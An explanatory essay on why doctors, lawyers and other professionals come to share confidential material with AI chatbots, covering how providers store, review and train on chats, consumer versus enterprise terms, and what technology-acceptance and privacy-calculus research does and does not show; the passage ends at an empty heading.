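# How professionals come to trust AI tools with sensitive material

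## What professionals share with AI tools, and what trust means here

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini write text in reply to a typed request, or prompt. Doctors, lawyers, researchers and journalists use them to draft letters, summarise documents and search records. Much of that work involves sensitive material, meaning information whose exposure could harm a client, patient, source, employer or the user, or breach a duty. According to a common account, professionals at first refuse to put anything confidential into a chatbot, then find it useful and share more with it over time. Several theories predict this shift, and researchers have begun to collect data to test whether it happens.

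An imaginary hospital physician illustrates the whole sequence. In her first weeks with ChatGPT, she asks only what a textbook could answer, such as the usual dose of a drug. Some months later, she pastes in a referral letter after removing the patient's name and date of birth. Within the year, she pastes in a whole file and asks for a clinical report. *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) includes a fictional prompt of this last kind. It has one line of instruction, followed by a man's full name, birth date and day of admission, his blood pressure and blood tests, his smoking, his father's fatal heart attack, the diagnosis and the treatment. Removing the name and date of birth from the referral letter doesn't make it fully safe to share, because the remaining details can still identify the patient. Mireshghallah and Li add in *Position* (2025) that language models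 can infer personal attributes from text that never states them.

The physician's story contains three claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others. The first is early reluctance, meaning that people hold back at the start. The second is growing comfort with entering confidential material as they use the tool. The third is disclosure of more sensitive material, where disclosure means entering information into an AI tool or giving the tool access to it, for instance by connecting a mailbox. The physician might stay wary for years but paste in the file anyway because her ward is short of staff. She might grow entirely comfortable but still ask only textbook questions because she has no other use for a chatbot at work. Or she might have pasted in a full file on the first day without hesitating, so that there was no reluctance to overcome.

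### Trust in competence and trust in confidentiality

Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects it to behave well. This condenses a definition from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), which concerns relations between two people at work. On their definition, trust does not depend on being able to monitor or control the other party, which suits the physician, who cannot inspect a provider's servers. The definition fits a chatbot less well, because Mayer and colleagues had in mind a party that seems to act of its own volition. The company behind the chatbot meets that condition more easily.

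Trust in competence is the belief that a tool does its task well, while trust in confidentiality is the belief that what one enters will not be kept, seen or used in unwanted ways. Mayer and colleagues distinguished such beliefs, which are grounds for trust, from the willingness to trust. They named three qualities that make a party trustworthy: ability, benevolence and integrity. Trust in competence depends on ability. Trust in confidentiality depends largely on integrity, which means that the company keeps its word and follows principles the user accepts. It also depends on the company's ability to keep data secure, which even a well-meaning company can lack.

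Mayer and colleagues argued that trust is specific to a domain. A manager may trust a technically gifted employee with analysis and still not send that person to an important customer. Similarly, after fifty good summaries the physician knows a lot about how well the tool summarizes but almost nothing about where the text went, because she can see errors in a summary but not how the text is stored or reviewed. Mayer and colleagues also asked whether trust on one task increases trust on an unrelated one. Under their model, judgements of ability may not carry over between dissimilar tasks. If they are right, good answers alone give the physician little reason to think her patients' data is safe.

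Familiarity, the knowledge of a tool that comes from using it, also grows over the year. Perceived usefulness, a user's belief that a tool improves their work, may grow too. Either could increase disclosure even if trust in confidentiality does not change. A physician who now saves an hour on each report has more reason to accept the risk of disclosure, even if she thinks the risk is as large as before. Whether she is wise to accept it depends on whether her trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable and safe the tool is. For confidentiality, that depends on her account, her settings and any contract that covers them.

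### Attitude, intention and behaviour

A physician who tells a researcher how safe she feels using a chatbot is reporting an attitude. If she says she would enter a patient's history next month, she is stating an intention. Only a record of her chats shows her behaviour. Mayer and colleagues similarly distinguished trust, which involves no risk in itself, from the act of taking a risk, which they wanted researchers to measure through actual behaviour. In their model, a person goes ahead with a particular act when their trust exceeds its perceived risk. The same level of trust can therefore lead the physician to paste in a laboratory value but hold back a psychiatric history.

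Disclosure can also happen without trust. Mayer and colleagues observed that people cooperate with parties they distrust when they lack alternatives, or when outside controls would punish a betrayal. A lawyer whose firm has bought a chatbot and expects her to use it may upload contracts without trusting the provider. Shadow AI, the use of AI tools at work without the employer's approval, is a further difficulty for surveys because employees have an obvious motive to keep quiet about it.

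### The path of a prompt

If the physician pastes her file into a personal ChatGPT account, the text goes to OpenAI's servers, where the model produces the report. OpenAI stores consumer content on its own systems and those of service providers, in the United States and around the world. Storage periods vary by company. Under Google's October 2026 *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Gemini chats expire after 18 months unless the user chooses three months, 36 months or no limit.

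People may read the file. OpenAI gives authorised staff and contractors access for four purposes: investigating abuse or security incidents, answering support requests, handling legal matters, and improving its models if the user has not opted out. Google's reviewers, some of whom work at outside firms, read a subset of chats. Google detaches chats from the user's account before sending them to those firms, but this does not in itself remove the patient's name from the physician's text. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. Both companies ask users not to enter sensitive or confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. In a proposed class action, two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled them about such review (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

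The file may also become training data. Nirschl and colleagues note that a model can memorise parts of its training text and reproduce them later, so training on a clinical file creates a separate risk. OpenAI may train on consumer chats unless the user opts out, and an opt-out covers only new conversations. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes an exception that a busy user could easily miss. If the user gives a reply a thumbs up or thumbs down, the company may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out. Mireshghallah and Li call the practice deceptive because a gesture of approval overrides a privacy setting. Under a comparable Gemini rule, a user who has switched off activity storage and then submits feedback also hands over the last 24 hours of chats.

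If the physician deletes her chat, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already separated the content from her identity or must keep it for security or legal reasons. OpenAI may keep a temporary chat, which never appears in her history, for up to 30 days, and Google may keep one for up to 72 hours. Deleting a chat does not remove its data from models already trained on it, as Anthropic acknowledges in *How long do you store my data?*, though it promises not to use deleted chats for future training.

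Governments and courts can demand data that a provider still holds. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026. In the previous six months, OpenAI received 75 such requests and disclosed data in 62 of those cases, while Anthropic received two. OpenAI's numbers are tiny for a service with more than 500 million weekly users, but a lawyer whose client is under investigation may face a higher risk than the average user. Parties to civil lawsuits can also seek chats. OpenAI accepts subpoenas through California courts, promises to notify the user first where the law allows, and may object if the party has not exhausted its efforts to get the material from its opponent (OpenAI, 2026).

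A court can even suspend deletion. From May to October 2025, an order in the New York Times' copyright suit required OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. The blogger Willison (2025) wrote that logs saved under the order remained accessible afterwards.

### Consumer and enterprise accounts

All of this applies to consumer accounts, which are personal accounts, free or paid, under the provider's standard terms. An enterprise account runs under a contract with an organisation, and the contract usually limits storage and training. Claude Pro and Claude Max, for instance, are paid plans but still consumer ones.

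Business and consumer terms differ most clearly on training. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* rules out training on an organisation's data unless the organisation opts in. Some other terms differ less than a buyer might expect. For example, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* repeats several retention periods from the company's consumer policy.

| Term | Consumer account | Enterprise account |
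|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training on chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | No, unless the organisation opts in |
| Anthropic: removal of a deleted chat from storage | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
| Anthropic: storage of chats that safety systems flag | Up to 2 years | Up to 2 years |
| Anthropic: storage of data tied to user feedback | 5 years | 5 years |

An enterprise contract also gives the employer more control over employees' data. Administrators of a ChatGPT workspace decide how long it keeps data, with a minimum of 90 days, according to OpenAI's entry in the Slack app directory. Colleagues do not automatically see one another's chats, but OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business* says a workspace owner can export a member's data where that option is available. The contract therefore gives an employee who types in a private worry more protection from the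 provider, but it can expose that worry to the employer.

The strictest arrangement is zero data retention, under which the provider keeps neither prompts nor replies after processing them. OpenAI offers it to eligible customers of its API, the interface through which an organisation's own software sends prompts. The arrangement does not cover images that OpenAI's systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material.

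Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept prompts and replies for at least 30 days on its most capable models, which now include Claude Fable 5.2, so that it can monitor for misuse. This applies even to customers who had zero retention before. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse shows only across many requests, as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. No employee can read the retained text by default, but approved reviewers can open it through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged it. A tamper-proof log records each access. By November, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers could get zero retention back until a system is ready that can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage.

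In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI instead previewed automated checks that look for patterns across requests and report only the type and severity of a problem to the company. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented the two policies as competing for business customers. A hospital or law firm that settled its data retention terms in 2025 may now have different terms for different models from the same provider.

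Whether the physician was reckless or compliant in pasting the file therefore depends on the kind of account, and researchers who count disclosures without recording the account type cannot tell which were which. Nirschl and colleagues did not record which version of ChatGPT their participants used, which is understandable because the enterprise plan was only five months old when they collected their data.

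### Comparing people and following one person

A survey might find that physicians who use a chatbot every day feel more comfortable entering patient data than physicians who use it once a month. This is a between-person comparison, and the difference may have several explanations. Using the chatbot may make physicians more comfortable, comfortable physicians may use it more, or a hospital's enterprise contract may increase both use and comfort. A within-person comparison measures whether the same physician feels or acts differently in December than she did in January. Researchers usually do this with a panel study, which surveys the same people several times, but they can also use a long record of one person's chats.

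Drop-out makes the between-person comparison even less reliable. Imagine that 100 physicians try a chatbot. Half rate their comfort with entering patient data at 8 out of 10 and half at 4, for an average of 6, and no one's rating changes. Over the year, 40 of the uneasy physicians and 5 of the comfortable ones stop using the tool. The 55 who remain average about 7.3. If a new group of users again averages 6, the experienced users seem to have become more comfortable through a year of practice, when their average is higher only because the uneasy physicians were more likely to quit.

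This limits the survey by Nirschl and colleagues, who questioned 224 people in Europe on a single occasion, all of whom already used ChatGPT for work. Participants with stronger general privacy concerns used it less often and for fewer purposes. The sample did not include anyone whose concerns had led them to refuse the tool or stop using it.

Following the same people over time removes the effect of fixed differences between them, such as a cautious temperament, but not the effect of other things that changed in the meantime. The physician's hospital may have signed a contract in June, or the model may have improved enough to make pasting the whole file worthwhile. Panels also lose members, and the drop-out problem returns if researchers stop questioning people who stop using the tool.

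## How theories of technology acceptance explain growing use

Since the 1980s, researchers in information systems, the field that studies how organisations use computers, have asked why some employees take up new software and others don't. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989), in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, called resistance among managers and professionals a widespread problem, since a system that people avoid cannot improve their work. The resulting theories explain why a reluctant person starts using a tool and keeps using it. They do not address disclosure, but they still bear on the physician's story because someone who opens a chatbot more often and for more tasks has more chances to enter sensitive material.

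### The technology acceptance model

The simplest of these theories is the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis developed in the 1980s. According to the model, people's beliefs about how useful a system would be at work and how easy it would be to use shape their intention to use it, and that intention leads to use. In *Technology Acceptance Model*, Marikyan and Papagiannidis (2023) trace the model to the theory of reasoned action, a theory from social psychology in which people form intentions from their own attitudes and from what they think important others want them to do. Davis left out the wishes of others and concentrated on the two beliefs about the system.

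Fred Davis measured perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use with six statements each, which respondents rate on a seven-point scale. The usefulness statements cover whether the system would help respondents work faster, perform better, produce more, be more effective and do their job more easily, and whether they would find it useful overall. The ease-of-use statements cover whether the system would be easy to learn, easy to control, clear, flexible, easy to master and easy to use overall. None of the twelve covers confidentiality, so a physician could give a chatbot the highest rating on every statement while believing that the provider's staff read everything she types.

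*Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) reported two studies. In one, 112 employees of an IBM laboratory in Toronto rated the usefulness and ease of use of an email system and a file editor available at work, and reported how much they used them. Usefulness correlated with reported use at 0.63 and ease of use at 0.45, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the other, 40 business students spent about an hour with two graphics programs and predicted whether they would use them in a job. The correlations with predicted use were higher, at 0.85 for usefulness and 0.59 for ease of use.

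Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other. Usefulness therefore accounted for about 40% of the variation in the IBM employees' reported use and about 72% in the students' predictions. The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because no student had used the programs in a job. Someone who has just rated a program as useful for work will probably also predict using it, whether or not she later does.

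In both studies, usefulness was more strongly linked to use than ease of use was. Davis's analysis also suggested that ease of use might affect use through usefulness, because people get more out of a system that takes less effort. That would favor chatbots, since a physician who never mastered her hospital's search software can type a request in ordinary language and get a usable letter on the first day.

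### The same students 14 weeks later

Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw followed 107 business students who had access to a word processor that was new to them. The students answered a questionnaire after a one-hour introduction and again 14 weeks later. The intentions they stated after the introduction correlated only 0.35 with their use of the program at the end of that period, accounting for about 12% of the variation in use. The intentions they stated at the end correlated 0.63 with their use.

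The rise from 0.35 to 0.63 has two plausible causes. By the end, the students knew the program and could judge better whether they wanted it. They also reported their intentions and their current use at the same time, and a student who already uses a program every week will naturally say that she intends to use it. Only the lower figure measures how well intentions predict later use. If it also holds for chatbots, a physician's refusal or enthusiasm in her first week is weak evidence of what she will do by the end of the year.

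The reasons behind the intentions changed as well. Ease of use had a small effect at first, but it faded. Usefulness continued to have a strong effect, and by the end it explained more than half of the variation in intentions. What the students thought others wanted of them had no effect at either point.

Davis and colleagues questioned the same students twice but analysed each round separately, comparing those who found the program useful with those who did not. Their results therefore show that usefulness came to dominate the choice of whether to use the program, but not that the typical student found it more useful in week 14 than in week one. The common account of reluctant professionals requires that kind of change within a person.

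### The unified theory and the role of experience

By 2003 researchers had at least eight models of technology acceptance, with 32 determinants between them. Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003), in *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, tested all eight on the same employees and merged them into the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT), which has four determinants. For a lawyer whose firm has just bought a chatbot, performance expectancy is her belief that it will help her do her job, which is close to perceived usefulness. Effort expectancy is how easy she thinks it is to use. Social influence is her sense that people who matter to her, such as the firm's partners, think she should use it. Facilitating conditions are the licence, training and technical help she believes are available.

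Performance expectancy, effort expectancy and social influence affect a lawyer's intention to use an AI tool. Facilitating conditions affect use directly, since a lawyer who intends to use the tool still cannot do so without a working login.

Venkatesh and colleagues followed 215 employees of four organisations who were starting to use a new system, such as software for online meetings or a tool for analysing bank accounts. In two of the organisations, employees had to use the system. Everyone answered questionnaires after training, then one month and three months after the system's introduction. The researchers measured use over six months from system logs, so they did not have to rely on employees to remember and report it accurately. They then repeated the study with 133 employees of two more organisations.

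Experience changed how strongly each belief predicted intention, but had almost no effect of its own in the pooled data. After training, performance expectancy had a standardised coefficient of 0.46 and effort expectancy one of 0.20, so the same difference in performance expectancy was associated with more than twice as large a difference in intention. At three months, performance expectancy had risen to 0.59, while effort expectancy had fallen to 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. Social influence mattered where the employer required the system, mostly at the beginning. Venkatesh and colleagues reasoned that newcomers rely on other people's opinions because they know too little to form well-informed ones, and that they can later decide from experience.

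If the lawyer follows this pattern, the partners' encouragement and her fear of fumbling with the tool will matter less over time, and how much she uses it will depend more on whether it helps with her cases.

The theory concerns how much weight these beliefs carry, but Venkatesh and colleagues also published the average ratings, which show whether employees' opinions of the systems improved. The averages below are for the first 215 employees, on a scale from 1 to 7.

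| Average rating | After training | After one month | After three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | 5.12 | 4.71 | 4.88 |
| Effort expectancy (higher means easier) | 4.56 | 5.72 | 5.88 |
| Anxiety about using the system | 3.11 | 3.07 | 2.99 |
| Intention to use the system | 4.07 | 4.19 | 4.24 |

Employees came to find the systems much easier to use but not more useful, and their intention to use them hardly changed. The repeat study had a similar result. The average rating for ease rose from 3.17 to 4.89, while usefulness went from 4.87 to 5.01 and intention from 4.02 to 4.07. Each set of averages covers the same number of employees at all three points, so uneasy users dropping out is unlikely to explain the results.

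This fits poorly with the idea that people steadily become more accepting of a technology as they use it, but it does not refute that idea for chatbots. The employees gave their first ratings after training, when some may already have changed their minds, and opposite changes in individual ratings can cancel out in an average. The systems also had fixed purposes. An accountant soon learns what an accounting package can do, but a chatbot user may keep discovering new tasks for months, and the provider may replace the model with a better one during that time.

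Venkatesh and colleagues concluded that their theory accounts for 70% of the variation in intention to use a system. To reach that figure, they treated each person's three questionnaires as separate observations and added some thirty terms for combinations of the determinants with age, gender, experience and whether use was voluntary. Without those combinations, and after adjustment for the number of terms, the model explained 27% to 38% of intention and 35% to 38% of use recorded in system logs. That is a respectable result for a short questionnaire, but most of the variation in how long people used the systems had other causes.

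### When a tool beats expectations

The models so far treat a belief as a starting point, while the expectation-confirmation model explains how use can change it. Bhattacherjee proposed the model in *Understanding Information Systems Continuance* (2001) to account for people who accept a system and later abandon it, which a theory of first acceptance cannot easily explain. He adapted it from consumer research, replacing the outcome studied there, repeat purchase, with the intention to continue using a system.

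Suppose the physician expects little of a chatbot and rates its usefulness at 3 out of 7. In her first month she asks it for standard letters with no patient details, and they turn out better than she expected. "Confirmation" is Bhattacherjee's term for how well experience meets expectations, and it is especially high when the tool exceeds them. It leaves her satisfied and raises her rating of the chatbot's usefulness, say to 5. The higher rating adds to her satisfaction, and both make her more inclined to keep using the chatbot. In the second month she tries it on longer documents.

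Her expectations have now risen too. A letter that would have impressed her in January only meets her expectations in March, so it raises her satisfaction less. If the pattern continues, her opinion should improve quickly at first and then level off, unless the tool gets better or she finds new uses for it.

The process can also reverse. If the chatbot invents a laboratory result in April, it falls short of the physician's expectations, which earlier successes have raised. According to *Expectation Confirmation Theory*, a review on Newcastle University's website, negative experiences affect satisfaction more than positive ones do. One invented result might therefore undo the effect of several good letters.

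Bhattacherjee tested the model in a survey of online banking customers and found the relationships he had predicted. Customers who were more satisfied with online banking, or who found it more useful, had stronger intentions to keep using it. Those whose expectations had been confirmed were more satisfied and found it more useful. But the survey covered existing users, who reported their expectations after the fact, and satisfied customers may remember having expected less than they did. Banking also differs from the physician's case because a bank already holds its customers' account records. Customers who keep using its website reveal little that the bank did not know, whereas the physician gives a new party information about somebody else.

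Confidentiality fits poorly into the cycle because the physician gets almost no feedback about it. The Newcastle review notes that people may rely on their initial expectations when a complex technology's performance is hard to evaluate. If she does, her opinion of the chatbot's letters should change a lot while her opinion of its data handling stays near where it began. Or she might count each month without a complaint or a leak as confirmation that her fears were exaggerated. Bhattacherjee's survey cannot settle which happens, since he did not measure beliefs about confidentiality.

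### Familiarity and trust as additions

Online shopping gave researchers a reason to add trust to these models. A customer could find a shop's website useful and easy to use and still refuse to enter a credit card number. Gefen, Karahanna and Straub (2003) pointed out that shoppers who see only a website cannot judge a seller as they would in person, and that online sellers can easily take advantage of them.

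Gefen's *E-commerce* (2000) separates trust from familiarity. It describes familiarity as an understanding of how a seller and its website work now, which people gain from earlier dealings. Trust concerns what the seller will do in future. A customer may know how to buy a book on a site and still wonder whether the shop will sell her address.

In a survey of 217 potential users about looking for and buying books on the internet, familiarity and trust were each associated with stronger intentions to do both. People who were more familiar with the seller also trusted it more, as the common account would predict, but the main influence on their trust was their general disposition to trust. If the same is true of chatbots, two physicians with a year's identical practice could differ widely in how far they trust the provider, and that difference could have existed before they used the tool.

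Gefen and colleagues combined trust with the technology acceptance model in a study of experienced online shoppers. Trust, usefulness and ease of use all predicted whether shoppers intended to use a shop's website. The researchers concluded that shoppers trusted a seller when they believed it had nothing to gain by cheating, saw safety mechanisms on the site, and found the site typical and easy to use. They also considered familiarity as a possible source of trust, but did not list it among the things that had built trust.

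Differences between the samples may explain why this result differs from Gefen's earlier one. Potential users range from complete strangers to regular visitors, while experienced customers all know their shop fairly well, so their familiarity varies less and is harder to relate to trust. Familiarity might therefore matter most in the first few encounters and little after that. Both studies compared people at one point in time, so neither can show a person's trust rising.

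Two of the sources of trust that Gefen and colleagues identified, a typical interface and ease of use, would be poor guides for the physician. A chatbot can look and work the same under a consumer account and an enterprise account, although the terms on using her text for training differ. She can learn more from the safeguards, provided that she checks what they cover. Weighing the provider's motives could also help her, since a company that may train on her text has something to gain from it.

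### From more use to more disclosure

Even a fully accurate acceptance model of use would not tell us what a physician types into an AI tool. Venkatesh and colleagues measured use as time in the system, so ten minutes on textbook questions would count the same as ten minutes on a named patient's file.

People who use an AI tool more may disclose more sensitive material without becoming more comfortable doing so. Suppose a physician sends ten prompts a week, one of which contains patient details. A year later she sends sixty, and the share with patient details is still one in ten. She now discloses six times a week instead of once, though she is no more willing to disclose on any given occasion. If she used all the additional prompts for lecture notes and travel plans, she would still disclose only once a week.

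Usefulness is more directly connected to disclosure when a task depends on the sensitive details. The physician can get a general description of heart failure without mentioning anyone, but an accurate discharge report requires the patient's findings. If she comes to value the chatbot mainly for reports, her intention to use it is in effect an intention to disclose. The acceptance models would then predict disclosure reasonably well, unless she had a safer way to do the same task, such as a tool her hospital has under contract.

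For other tasks, the model needs a measure of risk. The closest one in Venkatesh and colleagues' questionnaire is a set of statements about anxiety, one of which concerns the fear of losing a lot of information by hitting the wrong key, whereas the physician is afraid of exposing data. The unified theory excludes even this kind of anxiety as a direct cause of intention, because it added nothing once effort expectancy was in the model. A researcher could rewrite the statements about usefulness to concern entering client data, as some recent surveys do, and could add the loss of privacy, which other theories weigh against the benefit. The classic studies offer no evidence about how such a model would perform.

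### How far to trust the models' success

Part of the evidence for these models comes from asking similar questions under different names. Venkatesh and colleagues compared the scales used in eight models. One model included extrinsic motivation, the wish to use a system for rewards such as better performance or higher pay, and researchers measured it with the same six statements as perceived usefulness. Another included relative advantage, whose five statements concern speed, quality, ease, effectiveness and productivity. When all these scales predict intention about equally well, they repeat a single finding. Even the original model doesn't clearly separate usefulness from ease of use, because its usefulness scale includes a statement that the system makes the job easier.

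The measure of intention has a similar weakness. The unified theory asks respondents whether they intend, predict and plan to use the system in the coming months. Few people would agree with one of these statements and reject another, so the answers are highly consistent, but that consistency is little evidence of whether anyone will act on them.

Self-reported use creates a further problem. When one person rates a program's usefulness and, on the same form, estimates how often she uses it, a wish to seem consistent or a cheerful mood can push both answers up. The correlation between them then overstates how strongly the belief is connected with use. In *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* (1996), Szajna tested the revised model on an email system, using a record of actual use instead of self-reports. The model predicted intentions well, but she concluded that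 self-reported use may be a poor substitute for recorded use.

Venkatesh and colleagues' logs are the best answer to the objection that the link between intention and use is only a product of the questionnaire. Intention predicted how much time employees later spent in the system, whether use was voluntary or compulsory. The problem remains serious for shadow AI, because an employer's logs may miss personal accounts, which leaves researchers with self-reports.

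Benbasat and Barki made a broader criticism of the technology acceptance model (TAM) in *Quo vadis, TAM?* (2007). They argued that researchers had repeatedly confirmed that useful systems get used, but had rarely investigated what makes a system useful. Mathieson had noticed a similar problem in *Predicting User Intentions* (1991). He found that TAM predicted intentions slightly better than a rival, the theory of planned behaviour, but gave only very general information about what users thought of a system. The rival, which includes people's sense of control over an action, gave designers more information about what to change.

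Benbasat and Barki also objected that researchers had reduced use to its amount. Measuring how often people use a system doesn't show how they learn it, adapt it and invent purposes for it. It also doesn't show the physician's move from textbook questions to patient files. They thought so many researchers had added their own variables to the model that the literature had become more confused while giving an illusion of progress. They recommended that researchers return to the fuller set of beliefs in the theory of planned behaviour and study a wider range of behaviour over time.

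The replies came in the same issue of the *Journal of the Association for Information Systems*. Venkatesh, Davis and Morris defended the research in *Dead or Alive?* by comparing it with mature fields in psychology, where repeated tests had established how widely a result holds. They agreed that another replication would add little and proposed new directions. Their defence is fair for the link between usefulness and use, which has held up across many systems, but it does not address the complaint about what counts as use.

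Other replies went further than Benbasat and Barki. Bagozzi, who had helped to test the original model, argued that it was too simple, assumed that intention leads to action, and gave little attention to emotion, group decisions or self-control. Straub and Burton-Jones suspected that part of the link between usefulness and use arose because the same respondents reported both. Goodhue questioned the assumption that more use is better, since a system helps only if it suits the task. For a physician with a confidential file, whether a tool suits the task would have to depend partly on where it sends the text.

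## How theories of trust and privacy explain growing disclosure

Researchers who study privacy, and others who study trust in machines, have asked what makes people disclose information, a question the acceptance models leave open. Some of their theories attribute disclosure to a bargain, others to a feeling of control, a developing relationship or a judgement based on past performance. Most could explain why the physician moves from asking textbook questions to sharing a full patient file, but they differ on what has to change before she does.

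### The privacy calculus

According to the privacy calculus, people disclose information when they expect to gain more from it than they expect to lose. Laufer and Wolfe described this kind of weighing in 1977, and later researchers applied it to online shops and social media. In its simplest form, a person discloses when:

expected benefit > expected cost

The benefit is often certain, while the cost is only possible. Beke and colleagues, in *Consumers' Privacy Calculus*, give the example of drivers who let an insurer record how they drive. The drivers are sure of a discount, but a third party may or may not intercept their location data and misuse it. If B is the benefit, p the chance of harm as the person sees it, and L the size of the loss, the person discloses when:

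B > p × L

In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot saves the physician half an hour on a report, which she values at €30. She thinks there is a 1 in 500 chance that pasting in the file will lead to harm, which she puts at €20,000. The expected cost is €40, so she types the report herself. If a better model later saves her a full hour, the benefit rises to €60 and she pastes in the file, although she is as worried as before. She would also paste it in if the benefit stayed at €30 but a year without incident persuaded her that the chance of harm was only 1 in 1,000, because the expected cost would then be €20. Both changes lead her to disclose the file, but the first is a change in perceived usefulness and only the second is a growth in her trust in confidentiality.

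Researchers added trust to the calculus early. In *Information Privacy Concerns, Procedural Fairness, and Impersonal Trust*, Culnan and Armstrong (1999) studied whether consumers would let companies build profiles from their personal data. Among customers explicitly told about a company's fair information practices, those willing to be profiled were no less concerned about privacy than those who refused. They reasoned that customers have to depend on strangers they cannot supervise, and that fair procedures give customers a reason to trust those strangers. In the inequality, a believable promise of fair procedures lowers p, whether or not the company keeps it.

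Dinev and Hart (2006), in *An Extended Privacy Calculus Model for E-Commerce Transactions*, tested a fuller version of the privacy calculus on 369 respondents. Privacy concerns made people less willing to provide the information needed for an online purchase, but trust in the internet and interest in what the internet offered could together outweigh the perceived risk. Like much of the later research, the study measured what people intended to do. Peng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trade-Off*, reviewed 119 studies of the privacy calculus and found that 71 had measured people's intention or willingness to disclose, while 32 had examined disclosure itself. They cite an estimate that intentions explain only 28% of the variation in behaviour.

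A more serious gap for professionals is that none of the 119 studies in the review applied the calculus to disclosing information about somebody else. A shopper who enters her own address gets the discount and bears the risk, whereas the physician saves the half hour and the patient bears most of the risk. The physician's decision therefore depends on how much of the patient's loss she counts as her own. If the chance of harm is 1 in 500 and the benefit is worth €30, she pastes in the file when she counts that loss as less than €15,000. A conscientious physician might weigh a patient's loss more heavily than her own, and a tired one might think only of a possible reprimand. Studies of shoppers provide little evidence about which is typical.

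The evidence for the calculus is mixed even where people disclose their own data. Of the studies that Peng and colleagues reviewed, 95 found a statistically significant link between perceived costs and disclosure, and 24 did not. They attribute the missing links to poor measurement. A researcher might ask people whether they worry about companies collecting their data and then measure how much they tell their friends. Such mismatches affected 16 of the 24 studies without a significant link, but only 25 of the 95 with one. This supports their explanation, but the review's results for perceived benefits count against it. Of the 77 studies that found a significant link between perceived benefits and disclosure, 34 had mismatched measures and only 20 had clearly matching ones, so a mismatch evidently does not prevent studies from finding that link.

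Masur and Ranzini repeated three well-known studies of social network users, one of them on the privacy calculus. About two thirds of the original effects were again significant and in the same direction. An exception was the link between privacy concerns and disclosure, which had been negative but was positive in the new data, so people who worried more also shared more. This may be because people who have already shared a lot have more to worry about. If so, a survey at one point in time cannot show whether worry restrains disclosure, because disclosure also produces worry.

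Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, rejects the premise that people share just enough to balance benefit against risk, and points to widespread dissatisfaction with the state of privacy online. *Understanding situational online information disclosure as a privacy calculus* examined purchases from an unfamiliar seller and found that offering money could reduce disclosure when the seller asked for information of little relevance. This also counts against the simplest version of the privacy calculus, in which money adds to the benefit and should therefore increase disclosure. A defender of the calculus can answer that being paid for an irrelevant detail makes people suspicious, which raises the risk they perceive.

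That answer is plausible, but it shows how easily the theory can be made to fit any result. If researchers infer what someone expected to lose from what she then did, her choice will always seem to fit the theory. In a fair test, she would rate the benefit and the risk before deciding. It would be evidence against the theory if people often disclosed after rating the risk above the benefit, or if large changes in either rating did not affect what they disclosed.

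### The privacy paradox

People often say they value privacy highly and then give personal data away for very little. Researchers have called this the privacy paradox since 2007, though the observation is older. *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) describes a study from 2000 in which a talking 3D shopping assistant, a precursor of today's chatbots, asked online shoppers many personal questions that had no legitimate purpose. The researchers expected those most concerned about privacy to hold back, but most participants revealed enough in one session to build a fairly detailed profile, even though they had signed an agreement that let an unnamed party buy their data.

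In a German experiment that Solove also describes, people chose between two online shops selling the same DVDs. One charged a euro less but asked for the buyer's date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked for year of birth and favourite colour. Although 75% of participants said they had a very strong interest in data protection, almost all of them used the cheaper shop. In another study, Gmail users rated the automated scanning of their email at 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness. Only about 35% would pay to avoid it, and half of those would pay no more than $15 a year.

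Some commentators think behaviour reveals people's real views and conclude that people value privacy very little. Others reply that biases, manipulative design and inertia distort behaviour. Solove thinks the second group has the better argument, but he denies that there is any paradox, because surveys measure attitudes to privacy in general, while experiments record decisions about particular data, a particular recipient and a particular risk. Someone who gives a retailer her address for a dollar would not give it to a stalker, so the dollar doesn't measure how much she values her address, let alone her privacy. The DVD buyers may have judged that a shop bound by European data protection law was unlikely to harm them.

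On this view, a physician can say in a survey that patient confidentiality matters enormously to her and paste a referral letter into an AI tool the same afternoon without contradicting herself, because she may believe that this provider will do nothing harmful with this letter. If she is wrong, her mistake is about the risk rather than her values.

If Solove is right, specific worries should predict specific disclosures better than general worries do. Some evidence supports this. Peng and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis in which the way researchers measured privacy concerns accounted for about 55% of the variation in results, and questions closer to the behaviour being studied gave stronger and more consistent links. People would be truly inconsistent only if they expected harm from a particular disclosure to a particular recipient and still made it for a trivial gain. Such a case is hard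 to establish on Solove's account, because he also argues that people judge risk in snap decisions that can change from one moment to the next. If every moment counts as a separate context, no two statements or acts could conflict.

Solove adds that disclosure can grow out of resignation rather than comfort. He considers resignation rational because no one can read every policy, adjust every setting and foresee how thousands of organisations will combine their data. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar condition, privacy fatigue, in which managing privacy wears people down until they withhold less. A physician in this state would share more each month without trusting the provider any more than before.

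### The effect of feeling in control

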